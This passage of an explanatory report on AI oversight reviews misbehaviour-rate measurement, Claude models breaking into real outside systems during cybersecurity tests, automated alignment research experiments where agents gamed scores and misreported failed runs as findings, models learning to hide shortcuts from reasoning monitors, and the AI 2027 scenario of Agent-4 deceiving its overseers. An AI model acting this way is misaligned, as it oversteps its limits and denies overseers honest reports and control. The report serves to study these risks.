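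Models might also learn to shape their reasoning deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that leading models had little ability to do this, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on reading that reasoning. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, with very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than that of any model available in October. It already had this control when Google released it, but nobody knew because the test didn't exist yet. Such control isn't misbehaviour, though it would make misbehaviour easier to hide.

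### One reported rate, two possible worlds

The same difficulty affects every published rate of misbehaviour. What a developer can report is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases it detects:

reported rate = true rate × share detected

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and its developer catches half of the cases, so the developer reports a rate of 5%. A year later, a new model cheats on 6% of tasks and better monitors catch five-sixths of the cases, so the developer reports 5% again. The published rate is the same even though behaviour and detection have both improved a great deal.

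The reported rate can also change when behaviour doesn't. If the developer had kept the old model and only installed the better monitors, the rate would have risen from 5% to 8.3%, and journalists would probably have reported that the model was getting worse. If a later model cheated on 20% of tasks but hid three quarters of the cases, the reported rate would be 5% again.

Running current monitors on older models partly fixes this problem. In the example, the old model would score 8.3% on the new monitors and the new model 5%, which would show the improvement. So when newer audits find more misbehaviour in an old model than its developer first reported, that is not evidence that AI is getting worse. It shows that the original figure was too low, which is reason to suspect the latest model's figure too. Comparing models on the same monitors also assumes that the monitors catch the same share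 of cases in both, which is false if the newer model hides its cheating better, as the model did by the end of Google's run.

Developers can instead set tasks that have no honest solution, such as writing a program that has to pass contradictory tests. A model that passes must have cheated, so developers detect nearly all the cheating and the measured rate is close to the true one. But that rate applies only to impossible tasks. A model might cheat only when honest work can't succeed, or it might recognise the trap and behave better than usual.

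Planting known cheats among ordinary work and counting how many the monitors find gives an estimate of the share they detect. The estimate is most reliable for kinds of cheating that people have already thought of. A mathematical model covered later is meant to estimate the true and detected rates together. Without some such estimate, a rise or fall in reported misbehaviour is weak evidence about whether oversight is keeping pace.

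### Incidents and corrections

Some failures can be detected without sensitive tests because they affect outside parties. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate case.

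OpenAI published findings from its own security incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, and described the steps it was taking to strengthen its models' security, monitoring and alignment.

These disclosures are the best evidence that oversight still works in the ordinary sense that people found the problem, worked out what had happened, told the public and changed something. But they are a selected sample, because an incident is included only if somebody detects it and a company or an outside tester reports it. The absence of concealment in Anthropic's four cases is therefore weak evidence of how often models conceal things. The people involved also learned by accident what their models would do on the open internet.

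OpenAI's mathematics work is a clearer example of correction. On 6 October 2026 the company released results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs that a computer can check. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day and made more fixes later that month. Checking quickly found errors in material that few people could have produced. But mathematics is a best case for checking, and none of these errors was caught before publication.

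Not everyone inside the companies thinks this is enough. In September, as OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

These events bear on Hubinger's view that direct review still works. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he also gave reasons why the misalignment known at the time was easy to catch. Models stated their bad reasoning openly and misbehaved overtly, and researchers could bring the behaviour out with invented scenarios.

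A year later, each of these looks a little weaker. Google's run showed that a fairly ordinary training mistake can make a model stop stating its reasons. The overselling that Greenblatt describes is less overt than the blackmail Hubinger had in mind, though a direct question often exposes it. As for invented scenarios, the models in Anthropic's incidents treated a real situation as a simulation. If models act differently when they think nothing is at stake, their behaviour in a staged test, good or bad, is a less reliable guide to what they will do in a real situation.

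Hubinger's central claim has nonetheless held up fairly well. Investigators could reconstruct what the models had done in the incidents, Greenblatt could find the skipped work, and mathematicians could follow the corrections. Explaining the behaviour is harder. Greenblatt says that in many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the behaviour came from misalignment and how much from limited capability. Hubinger was also describing what a reviewer can understand with enough time, which someone with five minutes for each hour of agent work doesn't have. The clearest evidence against him would be a complete record that competent people had ample time to study and still misjudged, and none of these cases clearly fits that description.

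## Whether AI can do the overseeing: the argument over automated alignment research

If people have five minutes to review each hour of agent work, the obvious remedy is to have AI do more of the reviewing. Many optimistic forecasts go further and assume that AI systems will take over much of alignment research, with each generation helping to make the next one safe, and that people will be able to tell whether this is working.

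### The plan, one generation at a time

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a critique that Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving published in May 2026, starts by setting the plan out. In outline:

1. Developers build agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that these agents aren't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
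2. The agents and human researchers work out how to align the next generation, and collect evidence about whether they have succeeded.
3. The developers turn this evidence into a probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If the number is good enough, they deploy it, and it joins the workforce that studies the generation after.
4. Agents do a larger share of the work each time round. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, they take over primary responsibility.

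Early on, people still choose the goals and interpret the results. Later, agents propose research directions, invent the measures of success and assemble the safety evidence, while people act more like a funding body reading reports from its grantees. The plan is a chain, much like the nested oversight that Engels and colleagues simulated, and it depends on the first agents being trustworthy.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that we should try extremely hard to make automated alignment research work. His main reason is that if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety research still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time.

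Carlsmith also argues that Leike's intermediate goal, a trustworthy model that matches human experts at alignment research, is at least as feasible as building an aligned superintelligence unaided. He calls such a model an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. An aligned superintelligence would itself meet that description, so if people can build one unaided, they can build an alignment MVP. They may be able to build the MVP even if superintelligence is beyond them. This doesn't show that either is feasible, or that people would recognise an alignment MVP when they had one.

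The steps between generations can also be small, in the hope that current agents can do all the research needed to align a slightly stronger successor. Checking that research should be easier than producing it, as Leike argues in general, and at this stage people would only have to judge work of top-expert quality, as they already do with colleagues. But Carlsmith admits that people usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and may not have it for an AI.

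People can also check some kinds of research better than others. Carlsmith distinguishes work that can be scored numerically, work that resembles ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work, where reviewers can only think and argue. People have a fairly strong record of judging experimental science and a weak one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. He proposes automating the empirical research first, then using it to improve the tools for checking the rest. For example, AI agents could run many experiments on debate or on reading models' internal activity. Companies have commercial reasons to help, since AI that cheats on tests or plays to its users' biases is a nuisance in any kind of research.

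Carlsmith lists many ways automated alignment research could fail, including scheming agents and too little time, money or computing power. Still, he is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He makes an exception for deciding that a system is safe, which is partly conceptual work because it means combining many kinds of evidence into a single judgement of risk.

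### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues think that judgement is the weakest part of the plan. They worry that research could look convincing but contain errors nobody has noticed, so that a company deploys a misaligned system in good faith. They set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next generation, since developers would then at least know they had failed.

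They call the probability in step 3 the overall safety assessment. Whether it appears in a formal document or is one person's judgement, it is a forecast, and it has to be well calibrated as well as reassuring. If the next generation will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the generation after it.

Part of the difficulty is that developers can't directly measure what they care about, because they can't safely give a powerful system a real chance to seize control and watch what it does. They use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real system. Capabilities researchers rarely face this problem, because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust.

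Scientists have often made bad judgements of this kind and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could be wrong for decades without causing a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on having the chance to recover, because they might discover that an assessment was overoptimistic only when a misaligned system is deployed.

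All of this applies to human researchers too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI-generated research to be worse:

- Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on.
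- Agents produce research in much greater volume, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- Copies of one model share their weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- A solution for superintelligence might rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

The first of these has the most support, since it fits what Greenblatt saw when models oversold their work. The file name is a good example of an odd mistake, but it is easy to fix. The worry about arguments beyond human understanding is still speculative. Another risk arises once agents start to design the measures of success, because any subtle flaw in a measure will carry over into all later research that optimises for it.

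### When the evidence agrees with itself

Even if every piece of research is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine the results. Suppose a developer thinks its new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. The model passes three tests, and each pass is five times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming.

If the three tests are independent, the developer can multiply their odds of 5 to 1 to get 125 to 1, or a 99.2% chance that the model is safe. But if the second and third tests only repeat the first in different code, they add no evidence, and the odds stay at 5 to 1, or 83.3%. With the same test results, the chance that the model is scheming is 0.8% in the first case and 16.7% in the second, about twenty times higher.

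Real tests usually fall in between. Suppose one scheming model in ten would pass every test of this type, perhaps because it recognises them, while passing any single test still favours safety 5 to 1.

| Tests passed | If the tests are independent | If one schemer in ten passes them all | If the tests repeat one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 90.8% | 83.3% |
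| 10 | over 99.9999% | 90.9% | 83.3% |

With this shared blind spot, the probability levels off just below 91% however many tests the agents run. This is a problem for a plan whose main advantage is the amount of research agents can do. A developer who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would keep growing more certain from results that added almost no information.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new agent is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Reviewers might notice the shared theory, but other links are harder to see, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

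Existing methods of scalable oversight don't solve this. Debate and recursive reward modelling break a hard question into easier ones, mostly on the assumption that the answers are straightforward to combine, but combining them may be the hardest part of a safety assessment.

### What agents achieve when there is a score

Two experiments in 2026 show how good agents have become at alignment research with a measurable goal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong training, in which a small model teaches a larger one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, from 0 if the student did no better than its teacher to 1 if it did as well as a student trained on the correct answers.

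Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts, so they were partly optimising for the test itself. Their best method also worked on maths and coding problems, while another worked on maths but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because they extracted too weak a signal from the model.

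The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, they ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, which was often right. They also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. After the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks.

Both sides can find support in this work. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, as Leike's principle predicts. But when the agents chose their own directions, they quickly converged on a few approaches, and they did much better when the researchers gave each one a different starting point.

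*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on work closer to what developers do before releasing a model. Teams of five agents, now based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). The agents could see their scores but not the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark secret for each kind of misbehaviour.

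The best methods closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking but only 26% for sycophancy. On the secret benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model in all ten cases. The researchers also gave 28 people with AI safety experience up to eight hours each to propose methods. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

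They also tested something close to a single link in the chain by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already had some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is progress towards the plan, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered ten failures that people had already identified. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

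The experiment's own safeguards overlap in the way that Bowkis and colleagues describe. In the main experiments, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed which runs had cheated. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, and most of these were agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. That rate excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and a copy of the agent may well miss cheating that the agent itself would classify as acceptable. The agents' methods were also similar. On sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique.

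Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues but don't claim to refute them. They chose these problems because they could use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a method worked. The work also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a title that fits the results better.

### What happens without one

Agents have done worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer each. The agents, based on Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

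The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Two papers is a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. Even so, Bowkis and colleagues fear just this kind of error in a safety assessment, where an underpowered negative result would be treated as evidence of safety.

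The AI reviewers did their job better than the agents did the research, which is somewhat encouraging for oversight. The reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' papers, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, has less comforting results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, in November, none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

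GPT-6 Astra's mistake would matter a great deal in safety research, because an agent that made it while testing for dangerous behaviour could report runs that had returned nothing as evidence that a model was safe. However, Epoch's tasks weren't alignment research, and the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were capable of finding flaws in AI-written papers. Models may catch such errors more reliably when reviewing a finished paper than while doing the work themselves.

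### How good are the replies?

Defenders of the plan can point out that human research is also flawed and that its errors are correlated. Kirgis and colleagues describe two trials at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the papers that the first accepted. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people share biases and can also misjudge how evidence fits together.

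This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety would be assured if only people did the research. But it doesn't make the assessments any more reliable, and a misaligned system is just as dangerous if human researchers would have made the same mistake. People may also have the advantage of not all sharing the same assumptions. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good, though this also makes grading harder. Nine copies of Claude, by contrast, needed instructions to stop them converging.

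A better reply is that developers can use checks that fail for different reasons. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) recommends building about half a dozen largely independent ways to catch misalignment, including audits of a model's internals, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If one finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. No single check has to be reliable, because a misaligned model would have to get past all of them.

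In the earlier example, the chance that the model was safe was 90.8% after three tests with the shared blind spot, and further tests of the same type barely changed it. Adding a single 5-to-1 test without that blind spot would raise it to 98%. Developers should therefore care more about whether their checks share blind spots than about how many checks they have. Even tests that use different techniques may share a blind spot if the same AI model runs them all and interprets the results.

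Anthropic also admits that repetition weakens the checks. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes may select one that is good at passing. With excellent and varied checks, the developer might repeat this thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three checks, even a handful of rounds could be too many. The approach is meant for systems at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects the approach's assumptions to start failing beyond that level, and hopes that automated researchers will have found something better by then.

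The last reply is that the alternatives may be worse. Carlsmith considers hoping that the problem is easy or that progress is slow, relying on sustained global pauses, and rushing to create digital copies of human brains to do the research instead. He finds none of them more comforting. This is a reason to attempt the plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to succeed. Carlsmith thinks that slowing capability growth remains extremely important even if automation works, because frantic safety research in the middle of an AI boom would be very dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues don't call for abandoning automation, but they want researchers to work out how to train agents for hard-to-judge tasks before relying on those agents.

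### Evidence that would change the odds

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments with known answers. Researchers could give agents the records of a finished project too recent to be in their training data, and see whether they can complete it. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them with AI help. If the second team kept finding most of the errors as agents improved, including kinds that nobody had warned it about, that would be strong evidence for the plan.

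Researchers could also test the safety assessments directly. Suppose one team trains a large set of models, some deliberately misaligned, and another team uses agents to estimate the chance that each is safe. If the second team gives fifty models a 99% chance, it should be wrong about one at most. If five turn out to be misaligned, the assessors have probably been counting the same evidence several times. A good score would be encouraging but not decisive, because deliberately misaligned models may be easier to spot than one that became misaligned by accident.

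The sceptics' case would be stronger if AI-generated safety research passed thorough review and its errors were found only by chance, or if agents agreed with one another much more than with experts. Repeated failures of benchmark results to carry over to production models would also support it, though the Sonnet 4 trial is too small to be strong evidence.

Chen and colleagues propose using the history of AI models as a test. Researchers would train a forecaster on what developers knew about one generation and ask it to predict new or rare kinds of misbehaviour in the next. They could check its record on past models straight away and then have it publish predictions before each new release.

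## Written scenarios in which oversight holds or fails

The argument over automated alignment research depends on what would happen if a company tried it. One way to look for weak points is to write a scenario, a month-by-month story of a company that tries it. A scenario puts events in order and gives each one a cause, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step they think would go differently.

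Some writers mean their scenarios as forecasts, while others use them to test decisions. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five futures, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. CFG chose them partly for their variety, so that policymakers could look for policies that would work in all five. This test can be useful even if none of the five is likely.

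A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. If a scenario has eight steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a 43% chance. At 80% per step, it has a 17% chance. The essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* applies this reasoning to a hopeful scenario, the safety plan that Google published in April 2025. It lists eight of the conditions that must all hold for the plan to work. Readers often find a story more likely as it gains detail, because each detail makes it easier to picture. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

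Showing that one AI takeover scenario is improbable doesn't show that takeover itself is improbable, because many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial probability. For example, if takeover could happen in twenty different ways, with a 2% chance of each and no overlap, the total would be 40%.

### How *AI 2027* reaches its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races towards superintelligence. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group behind it is the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies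 and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

The authors wrote the racing ending first, and say they followed their guesses without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful way the story could go from roughly the same premises. Because they set out to make the second ending hopeful, we shouldn't read the two as a 50–50 forecast.

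The title of *AI 2027* is also easy to misread. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to its footnotes. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year and still expect AGI to arrive later, because the later years combined can be more likely than 2027.

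Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends. The authors consider 2027 much harder to predict, because by then AI is speeding up AI research. They think progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. Nearly all the events that matter for oversight happen in this less certain part.

By March 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer that no longer has to reason in words. A model that reasons in text must reduce each step to a token, which is a word or part of one. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries about 16.6 bits of information. The model's internal state contains thousands of numbers, and passing it back into the model could transmit over 1,000 times more information. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese". People can't easily read it, so they have to ask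 the model for a translation or try to decipher it with limited tools.

OpenBrain then follows much the same plan Bowkis and colleagues criticise. It tries to align Agent-3, checks whether this worked, and uses Agent-3 to help align the next model. The check is inconclusive. Agent-3 is caught lying less often as its honesty training goes on, but it may have become better at lying. It passes honesty tests on machine learning tasks with clear answers, but on more philosophical questions it still tells people what they want to hear. People need several days to double-check what it does in one day, so they rely on the older Agent-2 for much of the monitoring. Most of those involved assume that Agent-3 is aligned because they have no specific evidence that it isn't.

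By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. Nested oversight fails here because Agent-3, which has to help oversee Agent-4, can't understand Agent-4's neuralese, and Agent-4 knows how to look good to Agent-3. Agent-3 makes some attempt to align Agent-4, but it fails for much the same reasons that OpenBrain's staff failed with Agent-3. They couldn't judge success well enough, and the decision-makers weren't willing enough to give up performance for safety.

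The two endings diverge when OpenBrain has evidence that Agent-4 is working against it, and its leaders must decide whether to keep using it. In the racing ending, they keep using it, with a Chinese rival close behind. In the slowdown ending, they stop and build systems whose reasoning people can follow. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* quotes the plan, which begins with Safer-1, an AI researcher that is still misaligned but can be controlled because it thinks in English. AI systems do all the programming and most of the intellectual work, while people read the experiment reports and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and argue about what to do next.

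In their introduction to a podcast episode about the group's work, Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Even in the ending where oversight of AI succeeds, a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

### What the endings depend on

AI 2027 says its story would be importantly different, and more optimistic, if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English. In April 2025 it judged that no leading company had put neuralese into its main models, and it expected neuralese to become worthwhile by April 2027, so that prediction isn't due yet. It also says companies might train models to make their written reasoning look nice, until the models could pass messages that seemed harmless to a monitor. Google's accidental penalty had a similar but milder effect: it taught a model to stop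 mentioning its shortcuts. Monitors could therefore lose much of their value even if models go on writing in English.

The evidence on people's ability to judge success is mixed. Real agents have done well on alignment problems that came with a score and badly on research where they had to decide what counted as a good answer. This resembles the divide in Agent-3's honesty. But AI reviewers found many of the flaws in agents' papers. If reviewers keep improving at their current rate or faster, OpenBrain's failure to judge Agent-3 becomes less plausible.

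Experiments on models can't show whether a company's leaders would slow down. In the scenario, that decision depends heavily on competition with China. OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, which shows that senior people may argue for the scenario's more hopeful branch. It is unclear whether they would win that argument if a rival were two months behind.

Writing the chain out makes it possible to put numbers on these disagreements. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to reasoning becoming unreadable in time, a 70% chance to people then misjudging whether alignment has worked, and a 70% chance to leaders pressing on anyway. This route to failure has a probability of 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70, or 29%. Someone who is more cynical about leaders and makes the last figure 90% gets 38%. They agree about the technology and disagree about company boards. (Other researchers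 have turned the story into a mathematical model, which the next section covers.)

### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. In July 2025, three months after publication, it moved its median date for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. By January 2026, newspapers were reporting a delay, with headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

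*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. It found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By July, with more data, they put the pace of progress nearer 75% of what they had predicted.

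In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

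Their main reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, of which METR attributed perhaps 80% to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

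A forecast that moves this far on one partly redacted report could easily move again. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These results are somewhat reassuring, but some of the methods depend on what companies and their employees report about themselves.

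All of these revisions concern the speed of AI progress. The grades for 2025 cover benchmarks, revenue, computing power and AI's contribution to research, so good grades don't show that the scenario is right about Agent-4. Lifland and colleagues say companies aren't on track to align a superhuman researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Faster progress makes both steps more urgent because it leaves less time to improve oversight, but it isn't evidence that oversight methods will fail.

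The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than another revised forecast. In its plan, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

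Rodriguez and Cox write that the extra time would go towards solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The group thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for, but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

### Success by luck and ordinary precautions

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a more hopeful scenario, "success without dignity", which depends much less on governments acting wisely. Even assuming almost no growth in the groups working on AI risk and no surprising breakthroughs, he gives the world more than a 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover. He thinks danger is likely by default, but not certain.

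His story depends on some early luck. Developers build AI of roughly human ability mainly by training it to predict human writing, with a small amount of feedback, and it doesn't acquire ambitious goals. They then take fairly simple precautions. For example, they train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, and check random samples of these arguments in depth so that training rewards the sound ones. They also search hard for situations that make a model misbehave and train the misbehaviour out.

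If this works, safe systems may soon outnumber dangerous ones. People can then use the safe systems to enforce standards and watch for misaligned AI, which helps preserve that advantage. Karnofsky expects this process to look messy up close. He compares it to a bed net with large holes, which may still protect the person underneath from malaria.

OpenBrain also uses AI overseers and patches the problems it notices. The stories differ mostly in what they assume about training. Agent-4's training rewards success on difficult tasks but can check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so the model learns aims that its developers didn't want. In Karnofsky's story, any faults at human level are mild enough for imperfect checks to correct. Irving's question about whether small errors shrink or compound above human level applies here too.

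Kenton and colleagues found that a trained critic kept a weaker judge reliable for longer, which gives the watchdogs some experimental support. The lucky start has become harder to count on because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Karnofsky took comfort from its small role in the models of his time, though he guessed that the situation would get worse. He also suggests training models on their own internal states, but recognises that they might learn to disguise them. Google's penalty on written reasoning shows that this kind of training can easily backfire.

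### Ten levels of difficulty

Karnofsky and *AI 2027* each describe one kind of world. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) instead sorts possible worlds by the weakest method that would be enough to align very powerful AI. Martin builds on a suggestion by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, that alignment might be anything from very easy to impossible.

| Level | What would be enough |
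|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody sets reckless or harmful goals |
| 2 | Careful human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback extended by AI feedback that imitates it |
| 4 | Scalable oversight |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also examines a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
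| 8 | A theory of misalignment, worked out in advance |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

Up to level 3, developers can rely on a system that behaves well under human feedback. From level 4, a system capable enough to earn perfect human feedback has probably learned to give answers that people would approve of. Better oversight of its behaviour can still correct this at levels 4 and 5, but at level 6 overseers also need to look inside the model. At level 7 the model can evade that inspection as well. At level 8 its abilities grow so suddenly that nobody can experiment safely. Martin thinks the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large.

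In 2023 he placed both the methods in use and the methods the best models needed between levels 2 and 3. More capable models may need higher-level methods, so developers have to keep their methods ahead of what each new model requires. The levels give a rough measure of how far ahead or behind they are.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to levels 1–3, 40% to levels 4–6 and 30% to anything harder. Developers then have a 30% chance of success if they can carry out everything up to level 3, and 70% if they can carry out everything up to level 6. On these invented numbers, research on scalable oversight and models' internal workings could add as much as 40 percentage points to the chance of success.

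That sum leaves out the harm an insufficient method can do. Martin warns that such a method may make a system look aligned and more useful, which hides the problem and speeds up AI development. A method that is sufficient at level 4 could make things worse at level 7, and developers might not know which level they are at.

In a comment on the scale, John Wentworth disputes its order. He argues that human feedback directly rewards deceiving people, so merely instructing a model could be safer than training it on human approval. Joseph Bloom objects that the scale defines future AI systems by the tools that would fix them, before anyone has seen the systems. He says doctors would learn little from ranking diseases by how hard they are to cure if nobody understood them. Martin accepts that the scale is more useful for orienting people in governance and strategy than as science.

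### Five levels of effort

Martin's scale covers the difficulty of the problem, but the outcome also depends on how much effort people make. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five situations, including a Plan E that isn't in the title, and orders them by political will and the time this allows for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time or resources for safety |
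|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, using its lead over rivals | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little support | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

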